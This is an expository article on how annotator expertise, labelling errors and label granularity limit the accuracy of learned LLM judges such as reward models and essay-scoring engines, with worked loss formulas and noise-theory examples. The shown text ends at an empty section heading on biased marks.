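# How annotator expertise and label detail limit the accuracy of learned LLM judges

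## What a learned judge is and what its labels contain

A learned judge is a model that grades text by a standard it learned from labels that people, called annotators, gave to other text. Learned judges include essay-scoring engines, which predict the mark a human reader would award; metrics that score machine translations; and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers while developers train it. Their grading depends on their labels, so if most annotators miss a certain kind of medical error, the judge learns to miss it too.

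Developers use models as graders mainly because people are slow and expensive. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that one human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes over $10, while one verdict from a strong language model costs under a cent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common use of these graders, improves a language model by rewarding its better answers. Training can run for thousands of batches of new answers, and every answer needs a score, which is more than people could provide at any price. So people label a sample, a reward model learns from those labels, and the reward model scores the rest.

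### Learned judges and prompted judges

A prompted judge is a general language model that grades by following written instructions. It isn't trained for the job, so nobody has to label anything first. Lambert reprints a well-known example, the prompt for a chat test called MT-Bench. The instructions are to compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy, depth and other qualities, disregard their length and order, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie.

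Labels are used to evaluate a prompted judge, usually by measuring how well it agrees with people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a strict version of this check. At least three annotators and the model label the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that annotator comes closer to the remaining ones. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, with some allowance for its lower cost. Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when the labels are categories, the best possible model under this test always gives the majority's answer. If most annotators share a false belief, a model that answers correctly therefore gets a worse result. Bad labels distort the estimate of a prompted judge's quality but don't change the judge itself.

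Errors in the training labels damage a learned judge itself. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that judges trained on human evaluations "inevitably inherit the biases and inconsistencies" of the labelling. "Inevitably" seems too strong, since errors that annotators make independently partly cancel out over many labels, though errors that most of them make on the same kind of item do not.

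The boundary between learned and prompted judges is a little blurred. A judge is learned if labels changed its parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, but some learned judges write out a comparison before giving a verdict, as a prompted judge does. A prompted judge can also use labels, because its prompt can hold a few labelled examples. With four such examples, two models passed Calderon and colleagues' test on ratings of machine-written summaries, which none of the models had passed without them.

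*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), one of a series of datasets from the chipmaker Nvidia, allows a fairly clean comparison of a judge with and without training on labels. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 84.0% as a prompted judge on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two answers, and 91.5% after training on 6,766 labelled pairs. The benchmark has flaws. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the right and wrong answers to its maths questions differ in formatting, which a judge can exploit. Lambert thinks most teams need not train their own judge unless the task rests on private information.

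### From the annotator's screen into the training loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the judge's output is from the label. The form of the label determines the form of the loss.

Suppose a user asks why the Moon has phases. Answer A reads: "The Earth's shadow covers part of the Moon. The full cycle takes about 29.5 days." Answer B reads: "The Sun lights half of the Moon, and we see more or less of that half as the Moon goes round us." B is right. A's second sentence is true, but its first is a common mistake, since the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses, not phases.

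**A score.** An annotator who believes the shadow story gives A a 3 for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 4. The judge is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a number, and Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, train such a judge by regression, with the squared error as the loss:

$$L = (\hat{s} - s)^2$$

Here *s* is the annotators' score and *ŝ* is the judge's prediction. If the judge predicts 2.2, the loss is 0.64 and training pushes the prediction up towards 3. An astronomer might have given A a 1, in which case the loss would be 1.44 and training would push the same prediction down.

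**A correct/incorrect mark.** Here the judge outputs a probability *p* that the answer is correct, and the loss is the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\left[\, r \ln p + (1-r)\ln(1-p) \,\right]$$

The mark *r* is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so only one of the two terms counts for any label. A judge that gives A a 0.8 probability of being correct has a loss of 0.22 if the annotator marked A correct and 1.61 if the annotator marked it incorrect. The loss rises steeply as the judge becomes more confident in the opposite of the label. Reward models for mathematics commonly use this loss. An outcome reward model applies one mark, for the final answer, to the whole solution, while a process reward model needs a mark for every step.

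**A preferred response in a pair.** The annotator sees A and B together and picks one. Nobody has written down a score, so the judge has to invent scores that would explain the choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The probability that an annotator prefers A is the constant *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of A's score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to the power of each answer's score. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give even odds, a one-point lead for A gives a 73% chance that the annotator prefers it, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the judge scores B two points above A and the annotator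 picked B, the loss is 0.13. If the annotator believed the shadow story and picked A, the loss is 2.13, and training narrows a gap that the judge had got right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences, and adds that the formula does not imply that human values really are single numbers.

This loss leaves out much of what annotators entered. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators compared each pair and chose among seven options, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3), plus one for "neither is valid". Wang and colleagues kept the three closest choices, averaged them and rounded. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three lay more than two points apart, and the 22% that came out as ties. The plain Bradley-Terry loss then uses only which response won and ignores the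 strength of the preference.

Weighting each pair by that strength raised the RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%, and regression on helpfulness scores for the same answers reached 93.0%. These differences are small, but *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a much larger lead for regression with many base models trained on the same two sets of labels. However, the preference set lacks the tied pairs, so the two methods were not trained on exactly the same data.

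### Knowledge, practice and care

"Better annotators" can mean several things. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a measurement, in which the recorded label equals the true label plus an error. It divides the error into item difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and passing lapses from tiredness or distraction. Expertise and conscientiousness are both lasting tendencies, but anyone buying better labels needs to separate them because a lack of expertise and a lack of conscientiousness have different remedies.

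Expertise is knowledge of the subject, which here means knowing what causes the phases of the Moon. Practice in the labelling task includes knowing, for instance, that the instructions for the original *HelpSteer* (2023) dataset count an answer as less correct if it leaves out part of what the user asked, even when everything in it is true. Care means reading the whole answer and looking up what one does not know. A careful, practised annotator who doesn't know the subject can still give the shadow explanation a 3, and so can an astronomer in a hurry.

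The Nvidia datasets show that annotators can have some of these qualities without others. *HelpSteer2* used about 1,000 annotators in the United States. Wang and colleagues gave them detailed guidelines and had people review each annotation at least twice, but the annotators lacked programming expertise, so the team removed prompts that contained code. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the team included code again and hired annotators with software engineering experience for code, relevant degrees for science and mathematics, and fluency for other languages. They also let annotators search the internet, so a careful annotator could make up for some missing knowledge, but only after suspecting that something was wrong. A confident tone makes that suspicion less likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

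### Three ways for a label to be finer

Granularity, the fineness of a label, also has more than one meaning. The table labels answer A coarsely and then finely in each sense.

| What gets finer | Coarser label | Finer label |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of text | Whole answer: incorrect | First sentence: incorrect; second sentence: correct |
| Number of criteria | Helpfulness 1 | Helpfulness 1, correctness 1, coherence 4, verbosity 0 |
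| Points on the scale | Bad (out of "good" and "bad") | 1 (on a scale from 0 to 4) |

Translators who mark errors label an even smaller unit of text, the wrong word or phrase. Labels on smaller units show the judge where the error is. If all of answer A gets a single "incorrect" label, the judge has to learn from other examples that the 29.5 days were correct.

Adding criteria does not always add information. In *HelpSteer2*, the scores for correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, so one largely predicted the other. A judge trained on all five of that dataset's criteria scored 92.4% on RewardBench, compared with 93.0% for one trained on helpfulness alone. Wang and colleagues still argue for the extra criteria, because a judge that has to predict verbosity separately may be less likely to mistake length for quality.

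The number of points on the scale matters too, because five points were too few to record some differences that annotators could see. Wang and colleagues compared helpfulness scores with preferences and found that when two answers had the same score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases.

### Agreement and what it leaves out

Without a true label to check against, projects usually report how far their annotators agree. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. Suppose two people each mark 100 answers:

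| | Second annotator: correct | Second annotator: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: correct | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First annotator: incorrect | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 answers, or 90%. But both say "correct" nine times in ten, so they would often agree even if they never read a word. By chance alone both would say "correct" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and "incorrect" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the annotators filled:

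$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For scores on a scale, a weighted version counts a four-point disagreement much more heavily than a one-point disagreement. Correcting for chance matters with real data. In the summary ratings that Calderon and colleagues used, 89% of the human scores for one criterion were a 5, so two people assigning 5s at that rate without reading the summaries would both give a 5 about 79% of the time.

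Neither measure shows whether the labels are correct. If ten of the 85 answers that both annotators marked correct contain the shadow story, those ten labels are wrong, but kappa is still 0.44. If the annotators had agreed on all 100 answers, kappa would be 1 and those ten labels would still be wrong. Higher agreement on one task than on another also doesn't mean that its annotators have more expertise. In Calderon and colleagues' collection, experts who compared chatbot conversations agreed on 66% of items, while crowd workers agreed on 86% in the easier task of judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews.

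Defining error as departure from the consensus has the same problem, because a mistake that all the annotators share counts as the truth. Chew and colleagues used this definition for 500 sentence pairs with four annotators each, and found that ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of an error. They also tested whether annotators rejected their own labels when they saw them again two months later. This can catch a lapse, but someone who believes the shadow story will probably still believe it by then.

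Projects can also raise agreement by removing dissent. In *HelpSteer2*, kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 as Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, kept the three most similar annotations out of up to five, and removed annotators who often disagreed with the others. The filtering removed about half of all annotations. Much of that was presumably careless work that was worth removing, but a similar rule in *HelpSteer2-Preference* can also remove an expert who is right. In the Moon example, three annotators who believe the shadow story might enter −2, −2 and −1 in favour of answer A, while an astronomer enters +3 in favour of B. The rule would keep the three, drop the astronomer and record −2, so agreement would rise but the label would be wrong.

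Every subset of *HelpSteer3-Preference* went through this kind of filter. Kappa was 0.894 for science and 0.897 for code, both with specialist annotators, and 0.896 for general prompts without them, so the specialists' knowledge does not show in kappa.

Evidence that better labelling makes a better judge has to come from a measure other than agreement, and it is easy to misread. Llama 3 70B scored 66.1% on RewardBench after training on *HelpSteer* and 88.8% after training on *HelpSteer2*. *HelpSteer2* had at least three annotators per answer instead of one, but it also used different prompts and took its answers from stronger models, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the labels.

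Three questions need separate answers: whether better annotators or finer labels bring the labels closer to the truth, whether a judge that learns from those labels then grades more accurately, and which of the remaining label errors it copies. More accurate labels do not guarantee a more accurate judge, because a judge that learns from many cheap labels may already average out the mistakes that a better annotator would have avoided.

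## How labelling mistakes reach a trained judge

Wrong labels can change what a judge would learn even from unlimited labels, raise the number of labels it needs, and lower its test score without making it worse. A training set in which a quarter of the labels are wrong can therefore produce either a nearly perfect judge or one that repeats many of its annotators' mistakes, and the worse judge can score higher when tested on labels from the same annotators.

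### Learning from unlimited labels

Take the simplest kind of label, a correct/incorrect mark. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is correct, given its text. Suppose each annotator gives the wrong mark with probability *e*, which is below one half and has nothing to do with the answer. A "correct" mark can then arise in two ways: the answer is correct and the annotator got it right, or the answer is incorrect and the annotator got it wrong. Adding the two gives the probability of a "correct" mark:

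$$\tilde{p} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) gives the same formula. A judge flexible enough to fit its labels, and trained on an unlimited number of them, will output this probability instead of *p*. If annotators are wrong a quarter of the time, a certainly correct answer gets 0.75 and a certainly incorrect one gets 0.25. The judge is less confident than it should be, but its decisions are right. The formula gives one half when *p* is one half, whatever the value of *e*, and it rises as *p* rises, so every answer that belongs above one half stays above it.

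The error rate can even vary between answers. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that the best decisions stay the same exactly when the errors don't change any item's most likely label. Annotators could be wrong on 5% of easy answers and 45% of hard ones, and the judge would still learn the right verdicts. The condition fails when most annotators are wrong about an item. If 60% of them believe that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases, "correct" becomes the most likely label for that explanation, and more labels only make the judge more confident in the wrong verdict.

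One-sided errors can do damage well before that point. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) shows that, with unlimited training data, equal error rates in both directions are harmless up to 50%, while unequal rates typically are not. Suppose annotators fail 10% of correct answers but pass 40% of incorrect ones. Annotators who lack expertise probably err in this direction, since it is easier to overlook a mistake than to invent one. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, the judge learns that it has a 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.5*p* probability of being labelled correct. This exceeds one half whenever *p* is above 0.2, so the judge will pass an answer that has a 75% chance of being wrong.

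It still ranks the answers correctly, because 0.4 + 0.5*p* rises with *p*. A developer who knew the two error rates could fix the problem by raising the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.65. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives a more general repair, a corrected loss that subtracts the expected effect of the wrong labels. But both repairs need the error rates, and estimating those usually requires some true labels.

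The choice of loss can matter too. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) restates a well-known result: with unlimited data, uniformly random errors and a symmetric loss, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones. A loss is symmetric if its values for all possible labels add up to the same total whatever the classifier outputs. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its losses for "correct" and "incorrect" add up to 1.39 when the output is 0.5 and 2.41 when it is 0.9. A fully flexible judge doesn't need a symmetric loss, for the reason given above, but a judge too simple to fit the right probability for every answer may reach different decisions when trained on noisy labels than on clean ones.

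### Learning from a limited number of labels

Random errors do have a cost, which is that the judge needs more labels. Suppose it has to learn whether answers of a certain kind are mostly correct. With perfect labels, the share of "correct" marks would differ from one half by *p* − ½. With random errors the difference shrinks to (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − ½). The chance variation in that share falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for a difference half as large takes four times as many. In general:

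$$\text{labels needed} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

At an error rate of 10%, the judge needs about 1.6 times as many labels as it would if every label were correct. It needs 4 times as many at 25%, 25 times as many at 40%, and 100 times as many at 45%.

The factor 1 − 2*e* also appears in other derivations. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) studies a classifier built from a simple average of its training examples, and finds that random errors multiply the average by 1 − 2*e* without changing any decision. When the two error rates are equal, the corrected loss in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* is divided by the same factor, which makes each label's contribution more variable. The rule is only rough, and it understates the effect of errors on answers where careful annotators would be nearly unanimous, because a handful of clean labels would have been enough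 for those answers.

By this rule, a label from an expert who is wrong 10% of the time is worth about 2.6 labels from non-experts who are wrong 25% of the time. If the expert costs ten times as much per label, the non-expert labels are better value. This is the main argument for cheap labels, and it holds only if the errors are independent.

### What a test against noisy labels can show

Developers usually test a judge against labels from the same kind of annotators who supplied its training data, so the test labels contain errors too. Let *a* be the judge's true accuracy, and suppose its errors are unrelated to the annotators'. The judge agrees with a test label when both are right or both are wrong:

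$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With *e* at 0.25, a perfect judge scores 75%, the measurement ceiling for this test. A judge that is right on 90% of items scores 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%, so the test shows a five-point gap between the two judges when the true gap is ten. Two annotators agree with each other on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of items, so a judge can legitimately agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other.

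Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, calculate how annotator errors would affect the measured accuracy of a classifier that is right 99% of the time. If annotators are wrong on 20% of positive items and 30% of negative ones, the classifier's measured accuracy is 74% against a single annotator and 88% against the majority vote of five. Kappa between the annotators would be 0.25. Even with a kappa of 0.82, which would be a good result for most projects, measured accuracy is only 94% against one annotator.

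Resnick and colleagues warn against correcting a judge's measured accuracy for label errors. If *e* is 0.25 and a judge measures 70%, for example, solving the formula for true accuracy gives (0.70 − 0.25)/0.5, or 90%. They object that such corrections assume the judge's errors are unrelated to those in the labels. That assumption is hard to defend for a judge that learned from the same annotators.

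### When annotators make the same mistake

Now suppose that annotators share 10 of the 25 percentage points of error. They all mislabel one recognisable kind of item, perhaps answers that repeat a popular misconception such as the shadow story, which makes up 10% of the total. The other 15 points are independent errors spread over the remaining 90% of items.

A judge that learns from many such labels will average away the independent errors and copy the shared ones. It is right on 90% of items and repeats the annotators' shared mistakes on the other 10%. When tested against the same annotators, it scores 85%, because it agrees with them on that 10% and on the 75% of items they label correctly. A perfect judge agrees with them only on the 75%, so it scores ten points lower than the less accurate judge.

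Two annotators also agree more often, on 75% of items instead of 62.5%, although as many labels are wrong as before.

Resnick and colleagues give a similar example in which 10% of the labels are wrong. A perfect classifier scores 90% against these labels. A classifier that copies all the wrong labels and makes mistakes on another 10% of items also scores 90%, but is right on only 80% of items. Because the scores are the same, telling the two classifiers apart requires knowing how each one's errors overlap with the errors in the labels.

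Taking a majority vote over several labels per item reduces only the independent errors. If all errors are independent, a vote of three is wrong when at least two annotators are wrong, which happens with probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³, or 15.6% when *e* is 0.25. The table compares this with the case where 10 of the 25 percentage points of error are shared. The last two columns give the two judges' scores in that case.

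| Test label | Wrong labels, all errors independent | Wrong labels, 10 points shared | Perfect judge measures | Copying judge measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 25% | 25% | 75% | 85% |
| Majority of three | 15.6% | 16.7% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| Majority of very many | 0% | 10% | 90% | 100% |

With a large enough panel, the copying judge gets a perfect score and the perfect judge still scores ten points lower. Voting also makes labels less accurate on any item that most annotators get wrong. If three annotators each independently have a 60% chance of error, their majority is wrong 65% of the time. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi, 2018) reports simulations in which the accuracy of majority voting dropped steeply once too many of the labellers were poor.

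Collecting several votes per training item can be a poor use of money, even when all the errors are independent. At an error rate of 25%, training on single labels takes 4 times as many items as training on clean labels, and a majority vote of three cuts this to about 2.1 times. But each item then needs three labels, so the total number of labels is about 6.3 times the clean figure, and labelling more items once each would be cheaper. By the same rule, a vote of three does not save money at any error rate below one half, as long as new items cost nothing to find. A test set is different because voting raises its measurement ceiling.

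Real annotators share mistakes. Chu, Ma and Wang (2021), in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, examined two public sets of crowd labels. In a set of photographs, 61.0% of annotators mislabelled a street as "inside city" and 44.1% mislabelled open country as forest. In a set of music clips, 63.6% mislabelled metal as rock. These figures count the people who made each mistake rather than the number of wrong labels, but they do show that the mistakes were not independent. Chu and colleagues suggest that annotators use their own expertise on items they feel sure about and common sense on the rest, which would explain why they make the same mistakes on hard items.

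### Experts and crowds on ordinary text tasks

How much this matters in practice depends on the mix of independent and shared errors in real labels. Some of the clearest evidence comes from ordinary text labelling, where researchers can compare the labels from several groups of annotators with a carefully labelled reference set.

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) made the classic case for cheap labels in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label text that experts had already labelled. In one task, ten workers rated each of 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was overall. The 7,000 ratings cost $2. The researchers then averaged the ratings of different numbers of workers and measured how closely each average followed the experts' ratings.

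On average, four workers matched one expert, but the number varied widely by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers fell short, with a correlation of 0.69 against 0.71 for one expert. A few more workers might have closed that gap, so the result is only weak evidence that the workers shared an error.

The comparison also treats the experts' view as the truth, but experts make mistakes too. In another task, workers chose the meaning of the word "president" in 177 passages. Their majority vote differed from the expert label only once, on a sentence about the Egyptian president, which the expert label wrongly marked as meaning the head of a company. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a vote of ten workers matched the expert labels 89.7% of the time. Experts agreed with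 each other on 91% to 96% of items in parts of the same dataset.

Snow and colleagues also trained a simple system to predict the headline ratings. For five of the seven ratings, the system did better when trained on one worker label per headline than on a single expert's labels. They suggest that this is because every annotator, experts included, has personal biases, and a set of worker labels mixes the biases of several people. If so, it matters how a project divides up the labelling, because a judge trained on one person's labels can learn the bias that runs through all of them. When many people share the labelling, their biases behave more like independent error. The comparison may not hold for a capable model, though, because this system was very weak. Its average correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.12 when it learned from one expert and 0.19 when it learned from ten workers.

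*NOISEBENCH*, a more recent benchmark, makes a stronger case for experts. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) took 5,885 sentences from news articles in which annotators had marked the names of people, places, organisations and other entities. They collected several sets of labels for these sentences, trained the same model on each set, and tested every version on clean labels. The scores are F1, which is out of 100 and falls both when a model misses names and when it marks things that aren't names. The share of wrong labels is 100 minus the labels' own F1.

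| Source of the training labels | Wrong labels | F1 of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reference | 0% | 94.0 |
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 |
| Crowd, ideal aggregation | 15.3% | 86.7 |
| Crowd, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 |

For the "ideal aggregation" set, the researchers used the correct label whenever at least one crowd worker had given it. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the answer, but it shows how much the workers knew collectively and how much of that was lost in the majority vote. More than 60% of the errors in the majority-vote labels were names that the crowd had failed to mark. If one worker marks a name and the others overlook it, majority voting discards that label. The remaining 15.3% is roughly what no method of choosing among the workers' labels could have corrected.

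The model trained on the majority vote averaged away some errors. Its labels had an F1 of 63.4, and it scored 70.5 on the test sentences, which is still 23.5 points below the model trained on clean labels. The experts' errors lowered the score by 4.2 points. The comparison probably favors the experts slightly, because the clean reference began as a correction of their labels, but that is hardly enough to explain a gap this large.

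Merdjanovska and colleagues also tested whether the kind of error matters, apart from the amount. They added random errors to the clean labels, matching how often the real annotators had confused each pair of categories. The model scored 93.7 with 5.9% random errors, almost as high as with clean labels, but only 89.8 with the experts' 5.5% real errors. The gap was smaller for the crowd's labels, and for one set of labels, produced by automatic rules, the real errors did less harm than the random ones. On average, real errors lowered the score by 2.5 points more than random ones.

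A likely reason is that human mistakes follow patterns that a model can learn. In one example, a crowd worker marked "Swiss" as a place, which is an understandable mistake under the labelling rules, while the random procedure put a place label on "Grand Prix". Over 100 passes through the data, models trained with random errors learned the correct patterns first and memorised the errors later, while models trained with real errors fitted the wrong labels from the start. Stopping training at the best possible moment therefore gained less than a point on average. Removing every sentence that contained a wrong label raised the score for models trained on the crowd's majority vote from 70.5 to 86.0, even though it left less data.

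Label detail also affects how much the choice of annotator matters. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compares labels from crowd workers, students, a language model and an expert for 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the coarse version of the task, annotators recorded which aspects of the restaurant a sentence mentioned, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. In the finer version, they also marked the exact words that named the aspect. The table gives the F1 scores of Llama 3.1 8B after training on each set of labels.

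| Source of the training labels | Coarse labels | Labels with exact words |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

Using expert annotators instead of crowd workers gained less than one point with coarse labels and six points with finer ones. For two smaller models, the gaps on the finer task were about 9 and 13 points. Crowd workers often marked too many words or split one phrase into several pieces.

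The expert's advantage here came from practice, since nobody needs special knowledge to understand a restaurant review. The expert was a doctoral student who had worked on the original dataset and corrected its existing labels instead of starting afresh. Experts also produced the test labels, which favoured models that had learned the experts' conventions about where a phrase begins and ends. For all the models combined, the only significant difference Donhauser and colleagues report for the finer task is between crowd workers and students.

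In the same study, two students misread the instructions and marked every aspect that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral". Agreement among the students fell to about 51% in two of the five batches, compared with more than 80% in the others. Yet models trained on the students' coarse labels did about as well as those trained on the crowd's, presumably because the other students in each batch outvoted those who had misread the instructions.

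To get the language model's labels, the researchers ran Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, five times on each sentence and kept the majority label. The runs agreed with each other at 97% on the coarse task and 90% on the finer one, far more than any group of people did. But the fine-tuned Llama model did worse with these labels than with the students'. Runs of the same model are not independent, so they will mostly repeat the same mistakes, which a majority vote cannot remove.

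### How many annotators a judge is worth

A judge's raw score depends heavily on the quality of the test labels, so Resnick and colleagues propose reporting its "rater equivalence" instead. This is the smallest number of people whose combined labels would predict another person's label as well as the judge does.

To calculate a judge's rater equivalence, the researcher needs several labels for each item. The researcher holds back one annotator's labels as the test, then forms panels of one, two and three other annotators and scores each panel's combined labels against the held-back ones. The scores form a rising curve, and the judge's score falls somewhere along it. A rater equivalence of 1.96 means the judge does as well as a panel with two people on 96% of items and one person on the rest.

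The method of combining the panel's labels matters, because a clumsy one makes the panel look weak and the judge look strong. Resnick and colleagues recommend learning from the rest of the dataset how often, for instance, two "yes" labels and one "no" are followed by another "yes". They applied this to three existing systems:

- A classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 7.63 people, or 4.24 before they adjusted its probabilities to match how often people really saw an attack.
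- A system that rated the credibility of news events was worth 0.48 of a person, so asking one person about half of the events would have been as informative.
- The vote totals on Reddit, a discussion site, were worth 2.39 people as a guide to which of two pictures someone would prefer, although most of the pictures had hundreds or thousands of votes. A cruder way of combining the panel's labels gave 11.41.

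Rater equivalence suits tasks where the goal is to predict people's opinions. For such tasks, Resnick and colleagues also advise scoring a judge against one person at a time and averaging the results, because a majority vote hides disagreement. If 60% of people find each comment in a set offensive, a judge that labels them all offensive would score 60% on average against individuals, but close to 100% against the majority vote of a very large panel.

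Where there is a true answer, rater equivalence can mislead because it rewards a judge for sharing the annotators' mistakes. In the example with 10 points of shared error, the perfect judge agrees with a held-back annotator on 75% of items, the same as any other annotator does. If panels vote by majority and the score is simple agreement, the perfect judge is equivalent to exactly one annotator. The judge that copies the shared mistakes scores 85%, which no finite panel can match. Resnick and colleagues recommend getting true labels for at least a sample of the items in such tasks. They also show that a larger panel is not a safe substitute for true labels. In one of their constructed cases, a single annotator ranks two classifiers correctly but a vote of three reverses the order, though the differences are tiny and the reversal occurs only in a narrow range of error rates.

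### Whether a judge can surpass its annotators

A judge that averages away its annotators' independent errors can become more accurate than any of them. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a related possibility, which they called weak-to-strong generalization, by training a stronger model only on a weaker model's labels. The weaker model stood in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. The stronger model often became more accurate than the weaker one. However, *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models trained this way still do worse than models trained on true labels. A weak model also may not make the same kinds of mistakes as people, so the results may not carry over to human labels.

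In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) later tried to explain when the effect occurs. They call the model in training the "student" and whatever labels its data the "supervisor". In the simplest case they analyse, the student's error consists of the error it would make even with perfect labels, plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. The student filters out the rest of the supervisor's error, so it beats the supervisor when the error it filters out is larger than the error it would make with perfect labels.

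So the accuracy of the labels alone does not determine how good the student will be. In a small example from Li and Cai, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations. The student's error is 3 in one, which is better than its supervisors, but 6 in the other. The result depends on whether the student can represent the supervisors' largest errors. An annotator's misclick is unrelated to the text, so a judge can learn it only by memorising the individual example. But an annotator who believes the shadow story gives the same wrong label whenever the story appears, so a judge can easily learn the mistake.

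The mathematics covers only students whose output is a linear function of their labels, such as a simple predictive layer on a frozen model, so it excludes the full fine-tuning that many learned judges go through. The general picture still fits the NoiseBench results, where models nearly ignored a small number of random errors but learned human mistakes.

Several recent methods try to improve weak-to-strong training by choosing which labels to trust. *Trust Functions* uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a weak label is correct. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the most useful parts of a noisy set of labels to train a learned judge, a process reward model for reasoning in biology. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies training data in which some groups are so under-represented that a misleading feature can seem to predict the answer.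 After the usual training, its method trains the student again on the examples the student is most confident about. This could be risky with human labels, because a judge may be very confident about a mistake that all its annotators share.

Li and Cai prove that comparing supervisors with one another cannot reveal an error they all share, because it cancels out of their disagreements. They construct two situations that have the same texts and supervisor labels and differ only in the true labels. In one, a student trained on a certain supervisor's labels is better than that supervisor, and in the other it is worse. No amount of unlabelled text can show which situation a developer is in, but a modest number of true labels can. The number needed to decide how much weight to give each supervisor depends on how many supervisors there are and how much their students differ, not on the size of the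 student model.

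## Essay scoring: engines trained on human marks

Essay scoring is one of the oldest uses of learned judges. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 1966, when a program by Ellis Page reached correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 with human marks. An essay rarely has one correct mark, so researchers usually treat the average mark from a large pool of annotators as the truth. This lets them measure how much annotators differ, but any mistake the whole pool makes becomes part of the standard.

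### Severity, centrality and halo

Researchers in educational testing call an annotator's lasting marking habits "rater effects". A severe annotator gives lower marks than the work deserves, and a lenient one gives higher marks. Jin and Eckes (2022) describe severity or leniency as arguably the most widespread and damaging rater effect. They also note growing interest in centrality, the habit of staying near the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, give the example of someone who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

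Halo is a problem for labels with several criteria. An annotator who likes an essay's argument may also give it a high mark for grammar, regardless of the grammar's quality. The marks then contain less independent information than they seem to. Halo may explain part of the 0.94 correlation between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2, although some correlation is expected because correct answers are usually more helpful.

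Whether an engine copies these habits should depend partly on who marked which essays. Suppose one annotator in ten takes a point off every essay. If the organisers hand out essays at random, an essay's text is unrelated to who marked it, so the engine learns to mark a tenth of a point too low on average, and the rest of the effect is noise. If the severe annotator marks all the essays on one topic, the engine learns to take a whole point off essays on that topic. If every annotator avoids the top mark, the engine will rarely give it, however the organisers hand out the essays.

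### Biased marks in the training set

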